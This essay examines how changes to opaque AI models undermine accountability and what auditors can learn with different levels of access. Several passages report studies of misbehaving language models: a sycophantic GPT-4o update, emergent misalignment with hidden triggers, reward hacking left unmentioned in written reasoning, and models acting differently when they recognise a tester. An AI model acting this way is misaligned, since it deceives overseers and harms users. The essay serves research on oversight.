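Ferrario and Hatherley also look beyond retraining to changes in data feeds, decision thresholds, interfaces and human oversight, provided that these alter a model's outputs or how users should interpret them. *Configuration drift* is a change in a system's behaviour caused by changes to what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, filters or tools, while the model itself stays the same. For instance, if the bank lowers its cut-off from 20 to 10 per cent, the applicant whom version 2 rates at 14 per cent no longer gets the loan.

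Such drift can be unintentional. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with six specified personas, the characters that its AI agents present to users. When its developers moved it to a new development environment, three personas that nobody had specified replaced three of the original six. An AI assistant in the new environment had apparently made up the new ones. Several combined a name suggesting a particular ethnic background with a stereotyped role. This happened before any user had spoken to the system, so a check of the model alone would have missed it.

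Customers who use a language model over the internet can rarely tell configuration drift from a change of model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for bias in September 2025 and again a year later. Facchini asked the model whether to invest in a start-up that made a language-learning tool, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name, gender and university varied. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests in both rounds, to the same dated model name.

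In 2025, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received about €17,000 more on average than founders from less prestigious universities. A year later the gap was about €13,000, and a preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), though no single change remained significant under the strictest statistical correction. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the results hardly changed, which makes random variation a less likely explanation for the difference over the year.

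Facchini calls a change in how a provider delivers the same model "version drift", but the study can't show that this happened. OpenAI might have altered a filter or a default setting, or it might have put another model behind the old name. Google did the latter from 8 October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it documented the switch. A customer who missed the notice would have been using a different model under the old name without knowing it.

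### Language models that changed unexpectedly

An update to a language model can have wider effects than an update to a loan model, because the same parameters serve every task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, which was possible because OpenAI kept dated copies of its models available for a time. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide public.

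The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also objected to the programming test, which failed any answer that contained text besides the code and never checked whether the code was correct. In their view, the models' behaviour had changed rather than their capabilities. Fine-tuning alters behaviour easily, whereas a model gets its capabilities mostly from the long and expensive training that comes before.

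Chen and colleagues revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The March figure seems to contradict the claim that the model had only been guessing, but the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were divisible by a small number such as 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise a composite only if it had a small factor.

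The June version had also largely stopped following instructions to work through the problem in writing, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. In programming, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered dropped from 52 to 10 per cent, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 per cent of the June programs passed, against 52 per cent of the March ones. The June version's code was therefore better, but the formatting marks would still have broken any software that expected bare code.

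On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 per cent in March to 82.4 per cent in June, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. The compatibility score was therefore between about 0.91 and 0.95, which means that in June GPT-4 got wrong between about one in twenty and one in ten of the questions it had answered correctly in March. Part of this is chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

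OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it did to the models between March and June. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which summarises many of the changes but doesn't explain what caused them.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about a later failure. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had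 been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. Its first repair was a configuration change. It rewrote the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the sycophancy without changing the model, and then restored the old version.

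OpenAI eventually understood this update fairly well by Ferrario and Hatherley's standard, because it could name a likely cause and act on it. The update was still opaque by Hatherley's original definition, since an account of the rewards doesn't explain how the new parameters produced a flattering answer to a particular question. Users got this partial account only after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

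In the GPT-4o case, the new reward had an obvious connection with pleasing people. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a change in behaviour that was not so obviously connected with its cause. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it a set of open questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of the answers were seriously misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

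Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each exchange had asked for it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehavior, and the apparent purpose of supplying it seems to have mattered. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen little wrong.

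An operator can also hide or expose such damage by switching a model's written reasoning on or off. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on data of which up to three-quarters was harmful. The model appeared unaffected when it reasoned in writing before answering, but with reasoning off, the measured drift in its answers reached 30 percentage points. Operators often switch reasoning off to save time and money, so an updated model could pass a safety test with reasoning on and then behave worse for customers who use it with reasoning off.

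### A model that reveals less

In the cases so far, an observer who asked the right questions could see the new behaviour. Training can also make a model less informative about what it is doing. In a mild example, the June version of GPT-4 stopped showing its working, but an observer could see that it was missing. Google has reported a more troubling case, in which the model kept writing out its reasoning but omitted more of the important parts.

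*Reward hacking* occurs when a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model that is supposed to repair a program might tamper with the test that checks the repair. Models often mention such plans in their written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model, so the findings don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

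During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the rewards, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison is the best evidence that the penalty led the model to mention fewer of its hacks, though it comes from only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

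This is evolving opacity in the broad sense, but it doesn't quite fit Hatherley's definition of update opacity. That definition starts from a visible difference between two outputs, so someone can at least notice that there is something to explain. Here the later version could use the same shortcut to produce the same solution as the earlier one, and differ only in not mentioning the shortcut.

Developers may also fail to notice that a model can leave things out of its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures and adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because no test for such control existed yet. An overseer who judged Google's training run by the written reasoning alone would have concluded that reward hacking had fallen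 by more than half, although the solutions suggested that it had risen.

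## Does accountability need someone to understand the model, and must it be the public?

Nobody can fully explain the bank's large network, and each retraining makes any partial explanation out of date. Someone still has to answer for the refusal in March, which in Bovens's sense means explaining and justifying it to a body that can impose consequences. Some writers think this is impossible unless the bank can say why the model rated the applicant as it did. Others would accept proof that the model is usually right, or records showing that the bank followed a proper procedure.

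### Giving people reasons

Arguments for explanation usually start from the person affected by a decision. Buijsman (2026) collects several in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, and Vaassen that they need them to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that whoever uses AI to decide about people has power over them, and that good results alone don't make that power legitimate.

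An applicant who knows that debt weighed heavily in the decision can pay some off before trying again or point out that the bank counted one loan twice, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the model is accurate.

Such reasons are hard to find in an opaque model. LIME, a popular tool, takes one refused applicant, say Steve, and builds a simple linear formula that gives the same answer as the real model in his case. It then reports the formula's weights as the explanation. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object that another applicant, Stacey, would get a different formula, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere. Babic and Cohen (2024) had concluded that explanations of this kind often can't support judgements such as blame.

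Babic and colleagues think people should ask for a justification of an algorithm's decision instead of an understanding of how the algorithm works. A justification gives *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an act, rather than *motivating* reasons, which are what moved someone to act. An American appeals court, for example, examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't try to find out what actually moved the judge. Similarly, they think that a patient whom an algorithm places low in the queue for a kidney has a right to a justification of the ranking, in terms such as need and the chance of a successful transplant. Understanding the algorithm wouldn't be enough, because people would trust a perfectly readable algorithm less once they understood that it lowered the chances of patients who drive red sports cars.

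This is right about many decisions, but the comparison with judges has limits. A trial judge gives reasons at the time and has to stand by them, whereas the bank's staff would have to compose reasons for the network's output afterwards and could pick whichever sounded best. Some decisions are also wrong because of the motive behind them. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals court would want to know about a bribe. A regulator would likewise want to know whether the network used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, even if the applicant's debts would have justified a refusal.

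Updates make both explanation and justification harder. Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off debt on the bank's advice, but by then the new version gives most weight to time in the current job. The advice was accurate when given but turned out to be useless. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, finds that this leaves out many Black patients, and switches to treating the poorest first. Even if the combined figures end up balanced, the hospital ought to disclose the switch and may have to justify it. It can't do either if it doesn't know about the switch, which may happen when the switch results from retraining an opaque model.

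### Relying on a good record

Defenders of opaque models often reply that nobody needs reasons from a source that is reliably right. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea for computer simulations and called it *computational reliabilism*. They argue that a person has good grounds to believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that gives correct results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow the calculation: verification and validation of the program, tests of how robust its results are, its history of success and failure in use, and the knowledge of experts.

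Expert knowledge matters more here than it may seem. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of the view, considers an algorithm that identifies people as criminals. Someone who could see how it works might take that as reason to believe a suspect is a criminal, whereas a reliabilist would reject the algorithm as unreliable. Buijsman's version uses photographs of faces, and it fails for much the same reason as Sullivan's face-reading network: experts don't accept the supposed link between people's faces and the trait being predicted.

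The philosopher Alex London applied similar reasoning to medicine in 2019. According to Buijsman, London argued that accuracy should come before explanation wherever doctors don't understand the underlying causes, because less accurate systems miss diseases and send patients for needless tests. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain.

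In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?*, medical researcher Nigam Shah compares diagnostic models to weather forecasts. Most people care whether a forecast is right, not how the forecaster arrived at it. But Shah also thinks the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system denies someone a loan, a job interview or bail. This distinction is sensible because a patient mainly wants the diagnosis to be right, while someone refused a loan also wants to know whether the bank relied on something it should not have used.

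Hatherley objects that reliability is hard to compare. Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 90 per cent of patients and the hospital's doctors about 87 per cent, but for patients over 80 the model is right 78 per cent of the time and the doctors 85. The narrower group seems the better guide for a patient of 82, but the model might beat the doctors on that patient's disease. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one grouping to the others. The objection weakens as the model's lead grows, because if the model beat doctors in every group anyone could think of, the choice of grouping would not matter.

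An update can reopen even a settled comparison, because the model's track record comes from the earlier version. If the new version gets 930 of 1,000 fresh test cases right, its true accuracy is probably between 91 and 94 per cent, which may be precise enough. But if only 40 of those cases are patients over 80 and it gets 37 of them right, its accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 80 to 97 per cent. A hospital can narrow that range by waiting for more cases, but if it retrains the model every week, it will never see enough patients over 80 with any one version. It would have to show that the versions behave alike before combining their results.

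A reliable model doesn't guarantee reliable decisions either, because people often decide how to use its output. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was right 85 per cent of the time did worse and put in less effort than those whose AI was right 75 per cent of the time. In a study by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate, much as users might after a bad update.

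However, Buijsman reports that standard explanations, such as scores for how much each fact counted towards the model's output, have done little to improve people's decisions.

Reliabilism falls short for accountability mainly because reliability describes the model in general. It can justify the bank's choice to use the network, but "it is usually right" doesn't answer an applicant whom the network got wrong. Durán accepts a related point about medicine. He and Jongsma argue, in an article summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, that doctors shouldn't blindly follow a system's recommendations even if they have good reason to trust it.

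### Checking the procedure

When a court reviews an official's decision, it mostly asks whether the official had the authority, considered the right things and treated similar cases the same way. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, applies this standard to decisions made by computers. A decision-maker should be able to prove that it fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. Cryptography can let the decision-maker prove this while keeping the rule secret.

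*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes a broader view of procedure, borrowed from English administrative law. Cobbe and colleagues want institutions to keep records at every stage, from commissioning the system and choosing the training data to individual decisions and their effects, so that an outsider can review the whole process. Much of the information that reviewers lack is missing because staff never thought to record it, not because it is secret. They call this *unwitting opacity*. They also warn that an institution can hide what matters by disclosing too much.

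The court order in the nH Predict case fits this approach. According to Cofone, it required UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials and employees' performance records, and to disclose how its internal AI review board worked. Records like these could show how hard managers pushed staff to follow the tool.

Inherent opacity does little to obstruct this kind of review, but an institution can follow a proper procedure and still apply a bad rule. Kroll and colleagues, quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warn that the lessons in machine-made rules "may be biased or unfair nevertheless". The bank could prove that it had put every applicant through the same network even if the network disadvantaged one ethnic group. Reviewers therefore also need evidence about results.

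Records are most valuable when the model keeps changing, because without them nobody can reconstruct a decision made by an earlier version. But the bank can apply each version consistently and still treat applicants with the same details differently across versions. Suppose it refused one applicant in March and accepted another with identical details in April, each under the rule then in force. Whether the difference was fair depends on why the rule changed. Retraining on newer data is a reason to expect better predictions overall, but not a reason for this particular change.

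Reviewing the procedure is still the best way to start judging an institution, because it requires the least understanding of the model and the most candour from the people who run it. How much more someone needs to know depends on their job. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) holds that accountability requires evidence, the authority to decide, and understanding suited to the person's responsibility. A loan officer who can overrule the model needs to know where it tends to go wrong, and the director who approved it needs to know what it optimises for and how the bank tested it.

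### Who is to blame, and who has to pay

When an AI system causes harm, people often ask who is accountable without saying whether they mean who is to blame or who must compensate the victim. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 conference paper, separates these questions and argues that they require different information and that answering one doesn't settle the other. For example, parents may pay for a window their child broke without being to blame for it.

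Compensation usually requires less insight into the model. A court has to establish that the victim suffered a loss, that the decision caused it and that some rule makes the defendant pay. A legislature could make banks pay for every wrongful refusal, and then no one would need to inspect the network for signs of carelessness. Showing that a refusal was wrongful is harder in lending, because an applicant who was refused a loan had no chance to repay it. If the law makes only careless defendants pay, the court also has to consider fault, and compensation starts to require the same evidence as blame.

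Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have found out and what they chose to do. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that courts can trace responsibility through human intentions, since people choose what a model optimises for and where to deploy it. Tracing intentions identifies who made those choices, but it doesn't show whether they could have foreseen the result.

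Opacity can affect accountability by giving people an excuse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a justification, which shows that someone's conduct wasn't faulty, from an excuse, which admits the fault but blocks the blame. Ignorance is an excuse if the person couldn't reasonably have been expected to overcome it. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code could plausibly have said that nobody would expect the model to start recommending the enslavement of humanity, but a developer who did the same today could not. A bank also has a weak excuse if it chose an opaque network when a readable model would have worked as well.

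Updates can make it harder to hold anyone accountable without understanding the model. Suppose a vendor trains a model, the bank fine-tunes it, and it then starts refusing people it shouldn't. Someone has to work out whose changes were responsible, to assign blame and divide the cost. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a research problem in its own right. If someone kept a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, testing it might settle the question without anyone explaining how either version works.

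The nH Predict lawsuit raises both questions. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes the families' allegation that UnitedHealth knew the tool was usually wrong and counted on few patients appealing. If true, that would be strong grounds for blame, and the evidence would be in emails and minutes. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide, never the basis for a coverage decision. A court can check that defence against staff records too. To decide on compensation, it might need to know only whether the policy covered the care the company refused.

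Explanations can direct blame at the wrong target. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people may blame an algorithm if it appears to give reasons for its decisions. For example, if a chatbot apologises for refusing a loan and lists its grounds, the applicant might get angry with the chatbot instead of the bank.

### Human experts change their minds too

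A common objection to demands for transparency is that people are opaque too. Ross (2022) describes a dispute about this in *AI and the expert*. Zerilli and colleagues hold that proposed regulations would require more transparency from AI than from people, and more than is necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard but think it is appropriate.

Hatherley considers the same objection to worrying about updates, that it may seem unfair to complain only when a model changes. Doctors also revise their opinions without telling their colleagues, and committees revise the guidelines for treating diabetes or cancer without every doctor learning why.

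Hatherley replies first that unexplained changes cause trouble even when no model is involved. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, official advice on protective equipment kept changing for no clear reason, which left doctors confused and distrustful. But Hatherley thinks models are more worrying than human experts for several reasons. An expert can answer questions about a change of mind. People's judgement is also steadier, whereas a small update can change a model's answers dramatically. Users tend to accept a model's output without checking it, and one model can affect millions of decisions.

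The point about answering questions is weaker than it seems, because people are often wrong about their own motives, as Babic and colleagues note of judges, and a language model will readily produce an explanation of why its answer changed. A doctor's explanation is still more useful for accountability, because colleagues can hold the doctor to it in the next case.

Scale is a stronger reason to demand more evidence about a model than about a person. If one loan officer becomes stricter, an applicant can try another branch, but if the bank updates its network, every branch may change overnight. Scale also helps overseers, because an analyst can run the same 10,000 applications through the old and new versions of a network. Nobody could do that with a loan officer before and after they became stricter. It is reasonable to demand this extra evidence partly because it is available.

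### De Laat's case for closed doors

If someone has to examine the model, we still have to decide who. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, De Laat (2017) starts from total transparency, under which institutions would disclose to everyone what data they collected, how they built the model and how they use it. De Laat wants all three disclosed because they are so closely connected that nobody can account for one without the others. De Laat then tests this position against four objections.

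De Laat has none of these four concerns about a website that ranks hotels by guests' reviews. Publishing the formula encourages owners to clean the rooms better, which is what guests want. Predictive models are different because they rely on proxies, and people can sometimes change a proxy without changing what it is supposed to indicate.

The first objection is that publishing training data would threaten privacy, because the data would soon be put to other uses. De Laat would therefore show the data only to oversight bodies and let individuals inspect their own entries. This argument is convincing for raw records, but it does not justify hiding the model or summary figures about whose records the bank used.

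The second is that people would game the system. Tax evaders would learn that large charitable donations attract attention, and borrowers would learn that a lender counts credit cards against them. De Laat hopes that developers will eventually use proxies that nobody can manipulate, or models that keep adapting to manipulation. Until then, the public shouldn't see the proxies, though individuals could still get a report on the decision made about them. De Laat adds that publishing a model that uses race or religion could stigmatise whole groups, and again suggests restricting disclosure as one solution.

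Gaming is a serious problem for tax inspections but much less so for the bank's three-parameter model. An applicant who reads the formula and pays off debt has become a safer borrower, and nobody can erase a missed payment. De Laat hopes for adaptive models, but the article doesn't mention that overseers would find it harder to follow a model that keeps changing to defeat cheats. The argument from stigma is the weakest, since secrecy would also hide a discriminatory model from the people with the most reason to object to it.

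The third objection is that disclosure would take away companies' competitive edge. De Laat notes that firms can prosper while publishing their software, but expects most to keep resisting. As a compromise, de Laat proposes that boards bound to secrecy inspect algorithms, starting with those that serve public purposes and perhaps later including the private sector. De Laat presents this as a judgement about what is politically feasible.

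The fourth objection is that models are inherently opaque, which limits the benefits of disclosure rather than causing harm. De Laat adds briefly that developers increasingly update models as new data arrive, so any interpretation "is bound to change all the time".

De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should normally see everything. Individuals should get a full explanation of decisions about them, and developers should prefer interpretable models even if they are somewhat less accurate. De Laat thinks that without such models, accountability becomes a purely technical exercise. If models become both interpretable and hard to game, institutions could open them to the public.

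Only the first three objections support restricting access. Inherent opacity doesn't, because it affects an oversight body as much as the public. It also means nobody could give the refused applicant the full explanation de Laat promises. Interpretable models would solve this problem, and they are available for loans. But de Laat goes too far in saying that full accountability always needs them. They are essential only where someone is owed the reasons for an individual decision.

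The remark about updating deserves more weight than de Laat gives it, since even an interpretable model needs a fresh reading after each change.

The public still needs some information even if full access is restricted. Cobbe and colleagues ask why people should have to evaluate models that they often have no real choice about, and observe that most people care more about what a system is for and what it does. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk worries that publishing algorithms, or telling people what would have changed a decision, leaves citizens dependent on experts even though it is meant to empower them. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise how governments use algorithms.

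These concerns are compatible with closed inspection of the data and parameters. Without seeing any code, citizens can debate whether an insurer should predict the cost of care or the need for it, but someone has to tell them which it predicts. They also need enough published results to notice when an oversight body is failing. It was journalists who exposed the racial disparity in COMPAS's errors.

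### Relying on experts nobody can follow

Most people already depend on reasoning that they can't follow. They evacuate when forecasters predict a hurricane and take medicines on a doctor's advice. Ross argues that this kind of dependence could guide the use of opaque AI, and adapts three conditions from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 account of deferring to experts. The conditions are that neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the intended scale, that no transparent model could do it in practice, and that nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits of success must also outweigh the harm from failure.

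The bank's network doesn't qualify, because a readable model could probably do the same job. Ross gives predicting extreme weather and managing the global food supply as examples of more promising uses.

Laypeople can trust experts partly because institutions grant and can withdraw their licences, and partly because independent experts tend to agree. Ross suggests building several opaque models with different designs and training data and checking whether they reach the same decision. This check depends on the models making independent errors. If three models each get one case in ten wrong and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about the same case only once in a thousand. But if they all learned the same mistake from the same records, they could all be wrong about one case in ten, and their agreement would be no more reliable than one model's decision.

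Trust in experts also rests on a long history, which AI lacks. Ross tentatively proposes counting training epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of years. This is a poor substitute because an epoch usually repeats the same examples and doesn't show whether anyone who followed the model's advice was better off. Doctors are also licensed on the assumption that their skills won't change overnight, whereas an update can change a model that quickly.

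The comparison fails for a more basic reason. Another surgeon can follow a surgeon's reasoning and say whether it was sound, even when the patient can't, but nobody can do that for the bank's network. An expert has to judge the network from its behaviour, the records of how the bank built and used it, and whatever the expert can learn from its internals, and the public has to rely on that expert's judgement.

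## What can expert auditors find out about an opaque model?

An auditor who can't follow how the bank's network works can still learn a great deal about it, depending largely on how much access the bank gives. An auditor who can only submit applications can find out whom the network refuses. If the bank also provides the parameters, the training records and a chance to question the people who built the network, the auditor may find out which of the builders' decisions led to the refusals.

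### Degrees of access

Software testers have long distinguished between black-box, grey-box and white-box testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied these terms to AI audits and added a fourth kind of access, to information from outside the model:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. The bank's auditor could submit the same 1,000 applications twice, changing only the neighbourhood the second time, and count how many estimates moved.
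- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gave to each word it might have written next. Two chatbots may both refuse a dangerous request, but an auditor who sees the probabilities may notice that one of them nearly agreed.
- White-box access covers the whole model, including its parameters and the values its units take for each input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model and see what changes.
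- Outside-the-box access covers how the developer built the model and how people use it. It includes training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

White-box access helps most when failures are rare. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. With the parameters, the auditor can calculate a *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. In the three-parameter loan model, the gradient for each fact is p(1 − p) times the weight on that fact. For the refused applicant, whose p is 0.27, this gives:

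missed payments: 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.9 ≈ 0.18

share of income going on debt: 0.27 × 0.73 × 3 ≈ 0.59

If this applicant spent one more percentage point of their income on debt, their estimated risk would therefore rise by about 0.6 percentage points. For the large network, the same kind of calculation produces hundreds of such numbers at once. An auditor looking for cases that the network gets badly wrong can change an input in the direction that increases the error fastest, recalculate and repeat. This can reveal failures that random testing would almost never find.

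An auditor can also fine-tune a copy of a model to find out what it can do without its refusals. A chatbot that refuses to help with something dangerous may still be able to, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

An auditor who can only query a system also has trouble examining its parts separately. For example, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it. This matters because the operator can switch off a filter without changing the model.

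Companies worry that auditors with white-box access could leak the model's parameters. One solution is *de facto white-box* access, Casper and colleagues' term for letting auditors run any procedure on the model but not copy it.

Information from outside the model can answer questions that testing the model would not. If the network refuses too many people from one district, the training data might show that the bank had hardly ever lent there, so the network saw few borrowers from there who repaid. Documents are of limited use without someone to explain them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, because auditors need "access to people, primarily". Interviews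 can also uncover what nobody wrote down. For example, the bank's policy might require a loan officer to review every refusal, but the officers might say they have thirty seconds for each.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones for the model or to discover that a test is faulty and rerun it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three levels of access to make this more precise, from queries with minimal information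 up to white-box access with comprehensive information.

### What companies now allow

The outside audits of leading language models that Casper and colleagues knew of in early 2024 had relied on queries and a little documentation. Some auditors have since had much better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning in full. They also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. But each company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information.

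Testing a finished model may come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger then depends on both the model and the controls around it, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. An outsider who tests only the final version sees neither the internal use nor the controls. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

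Two companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, under rules that limit what the team can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

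OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce can review a known set of tests with limited access, but an auditor looking for what the company has left out needs to be able to look anywhere.

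### What testing alone can show

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines every day. An auditor with black-box access sends it 3,000 test questions and gets no dangerous answers. If *p* is the true share of dangerous answers, the chance of 3,000 safe ones in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean result one time in twenty is the solution of:

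(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of answers are dangerous. If the model answers a million questions a day, up to about 1,000 of those answers could still be dangerous.

If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. To lower the limit to one dangerous answer a day, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. The limit is much higher for small groups of users. If only 30 of the 3,000 questions came from pregnant patients, the auditor could say only that the failure rate for them was probably below about 10 per cent.

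The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, but most aren't. Auditors write the questions they think are relevant and miss some that patients will ask. A model with a hidden trigger, like the one Betley and colleagues trained, could pass any number of tests that lacked the trigger, and the formula would give the same reassuring limit. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

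Auditors can instead search for failures by following up every odd answer with harder questions. They will usually find more problems this way, but if they find none, they can't calculate a failure rate from that result, because its value depends on how good the searchers were.

### Models that recognise who is asking

Tests may also fail to resemble real use because the model responds to who is testing it. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) reports evidence of this from tests of Claude models in Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model its user's email address. The researchers used 280 identities, 70 each of well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers as those figures, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public.

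The user's identity was irrelevant to the tasks. In one, Claude said what it would do in an ethical dilemma and then how confident it was that it would act that way. Its stated confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. It also graded other answers slightly more harshly with the well-known figures, but refused borderline requests about as often with both groups.

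Some people had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families, and 22 of them expressed less confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16 models.

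Auditors who read only the models' reasoning would often have missed the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30 per cent of its written reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3 per cent of the time and still changed their behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent.

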